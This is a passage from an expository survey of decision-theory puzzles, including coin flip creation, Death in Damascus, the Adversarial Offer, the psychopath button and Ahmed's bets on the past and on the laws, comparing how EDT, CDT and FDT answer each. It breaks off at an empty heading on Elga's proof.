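Caspar Oesterheld's "two-boxing gene" replaces eye colour with something the agent normally can't see. The predictor looks for a gene that correlates with taking one box or two, and fills the opaque box accordingly. An EDT agent who hasn't had a genetic test takes one box, and one who knows her result takes both. A CDT agent takes both either way. FDT's verdict is less clear, because the problem doesn't specify why the gene and the choice are correlated. Treutlein (2017), in *Did EDT get it right all along?*, reports an argument by Wei Dai that UDT agents could one-box here. If the predictor learned which genes correlate with which choices by studying people, and UDT agents all one-box, then their genes will correlate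 with one-boxing. Reading the gene is then an indirect way of simulating their decision procedure. This seems right if the study included many UDT agents, but a single UDT agent among millions of ordinary people would hardly change the result.

Treutlein designed the "coin flip creation" problem to remove this ambiguity. The predictor tells the agent that he flipped a coin on the day he created her. If it landed heads, he made her someone who would take one box in this problem, and he put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it landed tails, he made her someone who would take both, and he left the opaque box empty. He may have given her a decision theory or just a fixed rule.

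EDT agents take one box and are certain of the million. CDT agents take both, because they cannot affect the coin. Treutlein expects agents who follow timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's 2010 forerunner of FDT, to take both too, since a coin is not a decision procedure and does not depend on one. He is less sure about UDT. One commenter argues that a selfish UDT agent would take one box, because it can prove from the description that one-boxing implies a full box. Treutlein asks whether a similar proof would also make it refrain from smoking in the lesion problem. In a second version of his problem, the predictor creates the agent in the same way but then simulates her choice and fills the box according to the simulation. Treutlein thinks UDT agents would probably one-box here, and he finds this odd, because the choice and the money are correlated exactly as before.

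If the agent learned how the coin landed, the correlation would disappear. But she may feel no urge that would reveal the result, because the coin may have determined how she makes decisions. Many people object that she then has no choice to make. Treutlein replies that physics determines everyone's choices, both here and in Newcomb's problem.

In a better objection from the comments, three teachers teach EDT, CDT and an FDT-like theory, respectively. Each raises one child from a heads flip and one from a tails flip. Whatever the children have learned, every heads child takes one box and every tails child takes both, so no theory wins more than another. Treutlein answers that the predictor could have arranged for tails children to find EDT unconvincing. But then the coin determines who becomes an EDT agent, so EDT agents' winnings are not evidence that EDT is good advice.

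Abram Demski's version of the smoking lesion uses robots instead of people and preserves the correlation even if everyone follows EDT. There are equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether it smokes or not. The tickle defence is blocked because a robot acts on its preferences without knowing what they are, and it cannot observe its own deliberation.

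Suppose that each robot also has a tiny chance of smoking at random, and that robots that dislike smoking smoke only at random. If smoke-lovers also smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and EDT smoke-lovers would start to smoke. If they all smoked, smoking would be almost conclusive evidence, and they would stop. They settle at a rate of smoking where 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers. Smoking is then worth 10 − 60 = −50 to a smoke-lover, and abstaining is also worth about −50, since about half of the abstainers are on the list. At this rate, smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke, only one and a half times as often as the other robots. CDT smoke-lovers always smoke, and the hunter destroys the same robots as before. FDT smoke-lovers also smoke if they treat the list as Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lesion. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the EDT robots,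 because they have made no observation that they would do better to ignore.

This is a sounder case against EDT than the original, but it depends on a badly designed robot, and the same design can count against CDT. Suppose the robots do not mind being destroyed, and a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking but loses 100 to a later illness if it is still alive. The other robots never want to smoke. An EDT smoke-lover can treat smoking as proof that it is a smoke-lover and therefore will not live to be ill, so it smokes and gains 10. A CDT smoke-lover that thinks it is equally likely to be either kind expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 from smoking, so it abstains. CDT's defenders can say that abstaining was right given what the robot believed, but the robot ignored evidence that its own choice would have supplied.

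### What separates a forecast from a gene

Nozick asked one-boxers in 1969 what is different about Newcomb's problem that lets them disregard dominance, if they follow it when a gene causes both the choice and the outcome. Yudkowsky thinks later writers too often overlooked this question.

Statistics alone cannot settle what an agent should do in these problems. The forum post *Counterfactuals* compares a perfect predictor with a lesion that acts on the brain from outside, through hormones, and always produces both smoking and cancer. Everyone who smokes or takes both boxes gets a small gain and a big loss. Gibbard and Harper saw no structural difference between Newcomb's problem and common-cause cases, and would follow dominance in both. Treutlein also treats them alike, but thinks that in each case an agent should choose the act that is good news, as long as it is still news.

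According to FDT, a forecast depends on how the agent decides and a gene does not. This holds even if the predictor has no working model of the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows for a predictor who merely consults a reliable appointment book, because the entries depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns.

The right response to a forecast based on old information is less clear. One commenter on Treutlein's post considers a predictor who examined the agent ten years ago. The commenter would take both boxes if the predictor had found out whether the agent would have one-boxed at that time in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but only one box if he had found out what the agent would do in the present problem, with its ten-year delay. The two predictors could have equally good records, so an FDT agent has to know how a forecast was made as well as how often such forecasts are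 right. *Cheating Death in Damascus* suggests that she can infer some of this from her conditional probabilities, but concedes that FDT still needs a general theory of when a prediction depends on her algorithm.

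## Death in Damascus, the psychopath button and other unstable choices

In the problems so far, a CDT agent ranks her acts in the same order whatever she expects to do. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better to her even if she is sure that she will take only one. In an unstable choice, the ranking depends on which act she expects to choose. As she becomes confident that she will choose one act, another starts to look better, and if she switches, the first looks better again. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares prefer such cases to Newcomb's problem as a test of decision theories, because they expect people to agree about the right answer.

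Gibbard and Harper introduced the standard example in 1978. In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Otherwise she lives, which is worth $1,000 to her. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting hers, and he cannot change it now. He is a perfect predictor, and she knows all of this.

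An EDT agent stays, because she expects to die whichever choice she makes, and fleeing costs a dollar. An FDT agent also stays, because she treats Death's prediction as depending on the output of her decision procedure. If she supposes that her procedure returns "flee", she must also suppose that Death is in Aleppo. These results don't require a perfect predictor. If Death were right 90% of the time, staying and fleeing would each give a 10% chance of survival, and both agents would still stay to save the dollar.

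### Deliberating to equilibrium

The decision is harder for the CDT agent. Her choice doesn't affect where Death is, so she uses the same probability for his location whether she supposes that she stays or that she flees. But she knows that he has predicted her choice, so that probability has to match her confidence about what she will do. If she is 90% confident that she will stay, she is 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying then gives her a 10% chance of a life worth $1,000, and fleeing gives her a 90% chance at a cost of $1.

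| Confidence that she will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 899 | Fleeing |
| 70% | 300 | 699 | Fleeing |
| 50.05% | 499.50 | 499.50 | Neither |
| 50% | 500 | 499 | Staying |

The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2012 that the first row does not yet show that CDT requires her to flee, because the result of the calculation is itself evidence. The agent thinks of herself as someone who maximizes expected utility, so when she finds that fleeing looks better, she should become more confident that she will flee. She should then become more confident that Death is in Aleppo, which makes fleeing look worse. Her first calculation ignored this evidence, although she could obtain it without giving anything up. She should therefore revise her beliefs and calculate again, until further calculation no longer changes them.

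The revisions have to be gradual. If she became certain of fleeing the moment it looked better, staying would then look better, and she would switch back and forth forever. With smaller steps, she reaches an equilibrium at which the two acts look equally good. If *p* is her probability of staying, this happens when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = *p* × 1,000 − 1, which gives *p* = 0.5005. Staying is slightly more likely than fleeing because fleeing costs a dollar more.

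Ratification is a simpler test built on the same idea. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best by CDT's calculation once the agent is confident she will perform it. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither staying nor fleeing is, so a rule that permits only ratifiable acts leaves the agent with no permitted option unless she can randomize.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do once she reaches equilibrium. Joyce says she may either stay or flee. Frank Arntzenius, who uses a similar model of deliberation, thinks that CDT ultimately determines only what she should believe about her choice, not which act is rational. Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory ought to guide action.

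To get a definite prediction, they assume that she decides by a mental coin toss, with a 50.05% chance of staying. If the coin gave her a 60% chance of staying instead, she would be 60% confident of staying and would then prefer to flee. The 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds an argument from accuracy. An agent who often faces such choices and is always 50.05% confident that she will stay should stay about that often, or her beliefs about herself are unreliable. The coin is unpredictable only to her and does not hide her from Death, since a perfect predictor also foresees how it lands.

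Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that rational people never make a choice they already expect to regret. An agent who simply picks a city violates this maxim, since she knows she will wish she had picked the other. A mixed decision avoids the problem while she is still undecided, because both cities look equally good. But once the coin has sent her to Aleppo, she knows Death is there too and wishes she had stayed in Damascus. Arntzenius and Wallace defended CDT by having deliberation end in a mixed decision. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this defence miscalculates expected utility in many unstable cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

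Others conclude that an agent should not be guided by a quantity that changes as she decides. Neal reports that Spencer and Wells would disallow decision rules based on quantities to which the agent lacks "stable access". The causal expected utility of going to Aleppo is such a quantity, because it falls as she becomes more confident that she will go.

In Damascus, CDT's advice costs the agent only about 50 cents on average, because she pays for a useless journey a little under half the time. The more serious oddity is that she values each act at $499.50 when she is certain that she will die, and this valuation becomes expensive when Ahmed adds a random coin to the problem.

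### The random coin

Arif Ahmed published the problem in 2014. The agent can now flee for free, and a stranger offers to sell her a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but he can only guess how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts perfectly which city she will choose, as before.

Without the coin she is sure to die, and with it she has a 50% chance of survival. An EDT agent therefore values buying it at 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499 and not buying it at $0. An FDT agent reaches the same figures, because Death's prediction matches the output of her usual decision procedure, but he cannot learn how the coin will land by predicting that procedure. The coin would be worth buying even if Death were far from perfect. If he predicts her choices without the coin correctly with probability *a*, her chance of survival without it is 1 − *a*, so she should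 buy it whenever *a* is above 0.501.

A CDT agent also values the coin at $499, because wherever Death is, it has a 50% chance of sending her to the other city. But she values staying at $1,000 times the probability that Death is in Aleppo, and fleeing at $1,000 times the probability that he is in Damascus. These two values add up to $1,000 whatever probabilities she assigns, so at least one of them is $500 or more. She therefore keeps her dollar and dies, whether or not she has deliberated to equilibrium.

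She believes that Death will be wherever she goes if she decides without the coin. But when she evaluates staying or fleeing, she varies her own location and holds his fixed, so her calculation includes a chance of escape that she does not believe she has. Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would refuse the coin in practice. They allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying it, so they offer a second case meant to be a problem for every standard version.

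### Death on Olympus

The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Death has again predicted where she will be. If he is wrong, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

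| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Agent stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Agent climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

The table's rows show where the agent goes, and its columns show where Death goes. Climbing is worse than either other act in every column, so both dominate it. A CDT agent therefore never climbs, however she deliberates, and she dies in one of the cities with nothing. EDT and FDT agents expect Death to be wherever they go, so they compare payoffs of $0, $0 and $500, and climb. Levinstein and Soares know of only one possible exception among versions of CDT, an unusual version by Wolfgang Spohn that also recommends one-boxing.

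The case is closer to Newcomb's problem than it looks. Without Aleppo, staying in Damascus pays $1 more than climbing if Death is in Damascus and $500 more if he is on Olympus. Climbing is therefore dominated, but like one-boxing, it is excellent evidence that the agent is in the better column. Instability affects only the choice between the two cities, not the argument against climbing. A two-boxer who accepts poverty in Newcomb's problem because she respects dominance can accept death in Damascus for the same reason. Levinstein and Soares are right that every standard version of CDT requires staying off the mountain, but this gives a committed two-boxer little new reason to change her mind.

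### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a CDT agent loses money when she could walk away with no loss. She therefore lacks the excuse available to a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, who can say that she never had a chance at the million because the box was already empty.

In the "Adversarial Offer", a seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to take. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate.

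If the buyer takes a box, which costs $1, there is only a 25% chance that it contains $3, so the seller makes $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on average. EDT and FDT agents therefore buy nothing. A CDT agent reasons that the boxes are already filled and that at least one contains money, since the seller cannot have predicted that he would take both. He must therefore think at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of being full. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he thinks, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty and worth only $0.75 on average.

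The seller doesn't need to be nearly this accurate. If she predicts which box he takes with probability 0.5 + *e*, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2*e*) in the box she expects him to leave. At 51% accuracy, $2.02 is enough to tempt the buyer and earn her about a cent per sale. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors based on its opponents' past moves. By October 2020 it had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

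A second version turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will be offered the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit in advance to refusing the boxes. A CDT agent knows on Monday that he will buy one of them and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both the cancellation and the boxes. This is a Dutch book, a set of deals that are individually acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the fault lies in Tuesday's choice.

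A causal decision theorist might compare this to the one-boxing contract in Newcomb's problem, which a CDT agent refuses once signing can no longer help to fill the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the cases differ because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday and the buyer learns nothing new overnight. His view changes only because he treats his future choice as something to predict and his present choice as something to decide.

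The most natural defence of CDT is that a sensible buyer would make himself unpredictable. If he tosses a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, he gets a full box at least half the time and makes money. But CDT always rates at least one of the boxes at least as highly as the coin toss, and a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically never tosses the coin. The seller can also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Randomizing then causes a loss of about $1, so a CDT agent avoids it and simply chooses a box, as she wants him to. Some agents, such as a deterministic program whose source code the seller has read, cannot make themselves unpredictable.

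Ratification does not help either. If the buyer is confident that he will take the first box, the second looks better, and vice versa. If he is confident that he will buy nothing, each box probably contains $3 and looks worth buying. Choosing between the boxes by tossing an unpredictable coin is ratifiable, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two ways of revising CDT. One is to choose on Tuesday according to the policy that CDT would have favoured on Monday. The buyer then refuses to pay the $0.20, because buying nothing on both days is a better policy. But he still loses money when the seller makes only one offer. The revision also makes his choice depend on irrelevant earlier decisions. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans his brain on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem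 on Saturday. He one-boxes, because he follows the policy that looked best before his first decision, which came before the scan. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would come after the scan, and he would two-box.

The other revision is more promising. The buyer considers a range of probabilities for each box, rather than a single one, and judges each act by its expected value under the worst of them. If the worst case for each box is a 25% chance of money, buying either one has an expected value of −$0.25, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the rule never favours a dominated act.

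The same pessimistic rule works well in some of the Death cases. If the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 for Death's location, staying in Damascus is worth $0 at worst and fleeing for a dollar is worth −$1 at worst, so she stays. The random coin is worth $499 in every case, so she buys it. She still won't climb Olympus. A causal decision theorist can therefore avoid most of these losses and keep dominance, but only by giving up the single set of probabilities that ordinary expected utility requires. The rule is also so cautious that she would turn down good bets whenever her range of probabilities is wide.

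### The psychopath button

Unlike the cases involving Death and the seller, Andy Egan's 2007 case against CDT has no predictor. *Egan and Agents*, a paper defending a modified form of EDT, quotes it in full. Paul is debating whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he very strongly prefers living in a world with psychopaths to dying. Egan concludes that pressing the button would be irrational for Paul.

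Egan gave no figures, but some are needed to see how the theories differ. Suppose that pressing the button is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is one and dies with the rest, and that not pressing is worth 0. Suppose also that he would be 95% sure he was a psychopath if he pressed, and 5% sure if he didn't.

If Paul starts out expecting to refrain, he thinks he is probably not a psychopath. CDT holds that belief fixed, so it values pressing at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 and recommends it. EDT instead uses the 95% probability that Paul is a psychopath if he presses, which gives 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 90 = −85, so it recommends refraining. *Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported Egan's verdict that Paul should refrain. David Lewis had compared evidential decision theorists to an ostrich, accusing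 them of avoiding bad news instead of bad outcomes. The paper applies the comparison to CDT instead, because Paul ignores bad news about what his act will cause if he presses.

Joyce replies that Paul has not finished deliberating. If he leans toward pressing, he should become more confident that he is a psychopath, and pressing should look worse. With the figures above, he is indifferent when he thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath, which happens when his probability of pressing is about 5.6%. If he decides by a coin with that bias, he leaves the button alone about 94% of the time. Levinstein and Soares accept that on this account CDT comes close to the right answer.

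Egan judged it irrational for Paul to press the button. Joyce's reply makes pressing rare but doesn't meet that objection, because on his account an agent at equilibrium may perform either act, so Paul does nothing irrational if he presses. The reply does show that Egan's case is weaker than it first appears, since CDT no longer advises Paul to press because of a belief that pressing would overturn.

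In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever case against CDT already exists. He thinks that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is also right about the button. A two-boxer might agree, because in both problems she must ignore the evidence her act gives her about a fact it cannot change. If that is acceptable when a million dollars is at stake, it is unclear why it would be unacceptable when her life is.

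But a two-boxer can point to a difference between the two problems. Two-boxing is better whether the opaque box is full or empty, so learning more about the box would never change her mind. Pressing is better for Paul only if he is not a psychopath, so he needs to know whether he is one, and pressing would be evidence about that. A philosopher can therefore consistently follow dominance in the first problem and recommend caution in the second, where neither option dominates.

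Two proposals roughly follow this path. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts Egan's counterexamples and develops a new theory meant to stay as close as possible to CDT. *Egan and Agents* starts from EDT instead. It considers a fact that the agent's act is evidence of but does not affect, and tests whether EDT would mislead her if that fact were already settled one way or the other. When it would, as in Newcomb's problem, she calculates as if her choice made no difference to the fact's probability, which gives CDT's answer. In Egan's case she keeps the ordinary evidential calculation and refrains.

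FDT's answer depends on what a psychopath is. Levinstein and Soares think the most natural view is that psychopaths are just people who would choose in certain ways in certain circumstances. On this view, whether Paul is a psychopath depends on the output of his decision procedure, even though pressing the button cannot cause him to have been born one. An FDT agent who supposes that her procedure returns "press" must also suppose that she is a psychopath and will die, so she always refrains, without having to work out an equilibrium. Her answer may change if psychopathy instead affects behaviour without going through the agent's reasoning, for reasons the next case illustrates.

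### The murder lesion

Joyce discussed this case in 2012, and critics of FDT could use it as a counterexample. An agent is aiming a gun at Alfred, a despot, and cares only about whether shooting will leave her fellow citizens better off. If she kills him, life in her country improves, but if she shoots and misses, he will make it much worse. In her population, 20% of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, only 10% shoot, and they always hit.

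| | Has the lesion | Lacks the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots | −30 | 10 |
| Does not shoot | 0 | 0 |

Before she takes her own choice into account, the agent has a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But shooting is strong evidence of the lesion. Out of every 100 people, 16 have the lesion and shoot, while 8 lack it and shoot, so two thirds of those who shoot have it. The expected value conditional on shooting is about −16.7, so an EDT agent does not shoot.

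The choice is unstable for a CDT agent. Shooting looks good at first, so she becomes more confident that she will shoot, and therefore that she has the lesion. She becomes indifferent between shooting and not shooting when her probability of having it reaches 25%, because 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0.

Levinstein and Soares conclude that CDT agents shoot 25% of the time, however strong the correlation between shooting and the lesion. They mistake the probability of having the lesion for the probability of shooting. At equilibrium, the lesion's probability is always 25%, but the probability of shooting depends on the correlation. With the stated rates, the lesion has a probability of 2/3 given that the agent shoots and 1/19 given that she does not. If *s* is her probability of shooting, then (2/3) × *s* + (1/19) × (1 − *s*) = 1/4, which gives *s* ≈ 0.32. Her probability of shooting falls to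 25% only as the correlation becomes perfect, so that she shoots exactly when she has the lesion.

The correction does not solve CDT's problem. If the same conditional probabilities hold for agents who shoot 32% of the time, those agents average about −5.4, while agents who never shoot get 0. With a perfect correlation, the shooters average −7.5, as Levinstein and Soares report. Joyce can answer that nobody who shoots at equilibrium believes refraining would have better effects, but the shooters' loss is as predictable as the buyer's in the Adversarial Offer.

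Levinstein and Soares argue that an FDT agent can't reason in the same way without knowing how the lesion affects her actions, even though her procedure's output does not affect whether she has the lesion. FDT's output is fixed once its inputs are fixed, just as the sum of two numbers is, so a lesion can't change that output. If the lesion nevertheless affects whether she shoots, it must sometimes override her decision procedure, and the story doesn't describe how.

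They fill in the gap by supposing that everyone has one of two built-in programs. With probability *y*, the first shoots automatically and the second refrains automatically. Otherwise, both do what FDT recommends. The lesion makes the first program more likely. FDT's recommendation then affects the same share, 1 − *y*, of people with and without the lesion. Among the people it affects, 20% have the lesion, as in the whole population, so a recommendation to shoot adds 2 × (1 − *y*) to the expected value, and FDT recommends shooting. Agents who shoot do worse on average than agents who don't, but only because of the automatic shooters, whom the recommendation cannot influence.

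If everyone in the population follows FDT and FDT recommends "shoot", this version does not fit Joyce's statistics. The shooting rates for people with and without the lesion would then add up to 2 − *y*, which is at least 1, but Joyce's rates of 80% and 10% add up to 0.9. His rates do fit if FDT recommends "refrain" and *y* = 0.9, but then an agent who accepts the argument for shooting changes the rates she started from. The smoking lesion has a similar fault, since its statistics fail in a population of EDT agents.

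Another reading is closer to Joyce's wording. Suppose anyone can decide to shoot, but the lesion affects whether she has the nerve to carry out the decision. Then 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it pull the trigger after deciding to. Deciding to shoot is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4, so an FDT agent decides not to. A CDT agent who treats the decision, rather than the movement of her finger, as her option gets the same figure and no longer faces an unstable choice. A detail that the original story leaves open therefore reverses FDT's verdict, which supports Levinstein and Soares's complaint that the case is underspecified.

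The psychopath button can be treated the same way. Suppose that psychopathy sometimes makes people press automatically and otherwise leaves their decision procedure in control, as often as in anyone else. An FDT agent with Paul's preferences then considers only what share of people whose procedure is in control are psychopaths. With the payoffs used earlier, she presses if that share is below 10%. Her agreement with Egan's intuition therefore depends on the view that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would choose.

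## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

A causal decision theorist can dismiss Newcomb's problem as unrealistic, since nobody has met a predictor who is never wrong. Ahmed devised two cases that need no predictor, only an agent who believes in determinism and someone who offers her a bet. Determinism is the view that the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If determinism is true, some fact about the distant past matches her choice as reliably as a perfect prediction would.

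Ahmed also assumes that the agent is free, at least in the sense that decision theory should tell her what to do. Philosophers call this combination of determinism and freedom soft determinism. In *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), Ahmed says that only a "space cadet" could seriously believe in a supernatural predictor, whereas some of his close friends are soft determinists.

### Betting on the Past

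A bookmaker has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it. P says that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now. She must take one of two bets:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

A CDT agent reasons that she cannot affect the past, so she uses the same probability *q* that P is true to evaluate both bets. Bet 1 is worth 10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more for every value of *q*, so she takes it.

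But if she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gains $1. An EDT agent therefore values the bets at −$1 and $1 and takes Bet 2. The other two outcomes in the table never occur, but CDT still gives them weight. The agent could win $10 only by taking Bet 1 after the past had determined that she would take Bet 2. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting, at odds of ten to one, that the laws of nature are about to fail.

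CDT's recommendation depends on the exact wording of P. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if P is the proposition that the past caused her to take Bet 2, she can make P false by taking Bet 1, so CDT also recommends Bet 2. Ahmed's more careful version of P concerns what the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, determines under the actual laws, but Schwarz thinks people still tend to hear the original version. He also asks how the bookmaker settles the bet. If he just looks at which bet she took, her winnings depend on her act and not on the distant past, and CDT again recommends Bet 2.

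In Schwarz's preferred version, which has no bookmaker, the agent strongly prefers that the world 10,000 years ago was in a state that leads to her lowering her hand, but she mildly enjoys raising it. Schwarz thinks this looks like Newcomb's problem, and he leans toward raising the hand, as CDT recommends. Ahmed reports that everyone he asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", chose Bet 2, including causal decision theorists. But they were judging the version with a bookmaker, where CDT may well recommend Bet 2 too, so their answers are weak evidence against CDT.

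### Betting on the Laws

Schwarz considers Ahmed's other case, from *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), the real challenge. A scientist is 99% confident that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. She must affirm or deny L, and she cares only about telling the truth, so a true statement is worth 1 to her and a false one 0. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT values each act by what would happen if she performed it. If L is true, any world in which she acts differently must have a different past or different laws. On Lewis's standard account, the past stays the same until just before the act, when a "small miracle" slightly violates the actual laws. For example, one neuron fires that in fact did not. Everything then proceeds normally. Since L allows no exceptions, L is false in that world.

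| Actual situation | If she affirmed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms it | She tells the truth | She tells the truth, because a miracle has made L false |
| L is true and she denies it | She says something false, because a miracle has made L false | She says something false |
| L is false | She says something false | She tells the truth |

Denying L is never worse than affirming it, and it is better if L is false. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will affirm L, whether or not L is true. Affirming is then worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and denying is worth 0.495 + 0.01 = 0.505. CDT favours denial unless she is completely certain of L.

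In *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 blog post, Schwarz imagines her explaining to a colleague why she denies L even though she believes it. She says that because she is denying L, it would have been false if she had affirmed it, so she had no way to tell the truth. This explanation is unlikely to satisfy the colleague.

### Whether the agent has a real choice

Sobel and Joyce argue that deterministic cases like Betting on the Past are not genuine decisions. An agent who was certain of P would know that she was going to take Bet 2, so she would have nothing left to decide. Even without that certainty, she knows that only one bet is compatible with the past and the laws, though she may not know which. Sandgren and Williamson object in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) that a determinist believes this about all her choices, so Sobel's argument would leave her with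 no decisions.

Joyce argues more narrowly that the agent in Betting on the Past is trying to find out what she will do, not choosing. Her payoffs depend on P, and whether P is true settles her act. By contrast, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to consider only whether it will rain, and neither possibility determines what she does.

Sandgren and Williamson answer with a case in which the past rules out exactly one of three acts, A, B and C, and the agent does not know which. A pays $100 if the past has ruled it out and nothing otherwise. B and C each pay $10 unless the past has ruled them out. The agent has a real choice by Joyce's standard, because two acts are always left. Anyone who performs A gets nothing, and anyone who performs B or C gets $10. Yet if she starts by thinking each act is equally likely to have been ruled out, CDT values A at about $33 and the others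 at less than $7. Deliberating to equilibrium hardly helps, since she still has a 17 in 19 chance of performing A. Calling Betting on the Past a non-decision therefore does not remove the fault in CDT's calculation.

Ahmed argues that giving up determinism does not help either. Suppose the laws leave some things to chance, and a fact Q about the distant past is 20% likely if the agent performs one act and 80% likely if she performs the other. The first act pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not, while the other pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. The first act dominates, but it loses 20 cents on average, while the other gains 20 cents. This version is much less awkward for CDT, because it is in effect a Newcomb problem with an 80% accurate predictor. Two-boxers already accept worse average results in that problem, and this version doesn't involve the certain loss that made Bet 1 look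 absurd.

### Holding the laws fixed

Another reply changes what the agent holds fixed. Cian Dorr has defended an account of counterfactuals on which, if she had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have differed in microscopic ways. CDT then recommends affirming L and taking Bet 2. But Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) shows that the same problem returns in a bet on history. Suppose a determinist is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, and must affirm or deny that it was. If she affirms it and is right, then on Dorr's account the past would have been different if she had denied it, so the denial could have been true as well. CDT therefore permits her to deny something she is almost certain of.

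Williamson and Sandgren want to keep both the past and the laws fixed. No possible world allows this, so they add impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws determine that she affirms L but she denies it anyway. These worlds are otherwise as ordinary as they can be. L then has the same truth value whichever act she supposes, so affirming it is worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. For readers who dislike impossible worlds, they suggest treating the bet as one on the laws of the actual world. A miracle in some other world does not affect whether L is true in this one, so the values are the same.

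Schwarz proposed something similar in his 2014 post, but he was uneasy about assigning a value to an outcome that contains a contradiction. More immediately, this repair brings back the problem in Betting on the Past. If both the past and the laws are fixed, so is P, and Bet 1 dominates again. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine the repair with "selective" CDT, a rule from their earlier paper under which the agent ignores any outcome that she knows would break the laws and rescales her remaining probabilities. That leaves only the $1 loss for Bet 1 and only the $1 gain for Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. She still takes both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem, because no law that she knows of prevents a two-boxer from finding the million.

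The rule depends heavily on certainty. Suppose she is only 99% sure that the past and the laws determine a choice that matches P. People who take Bet 1 then lose about 89 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain about 89 cents. If the rule excludes only outcomes that she is certain are unlawful, this 1% doubt switches its advice to Bet 1. A threshold below certainty avoids that result but is arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave the question open and say that they have no firm intuitions about the case.

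Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, avoids the sudden switch by combining EDT and CDT. The agent calculates one value for an act using EDT, on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and another using CDT, on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the two values, weighting each by how likely she thinks its assumption is. This requires Kment to reject the general dominance principle behind two-boxing, and his theory departs from CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem.

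### Elga's proof

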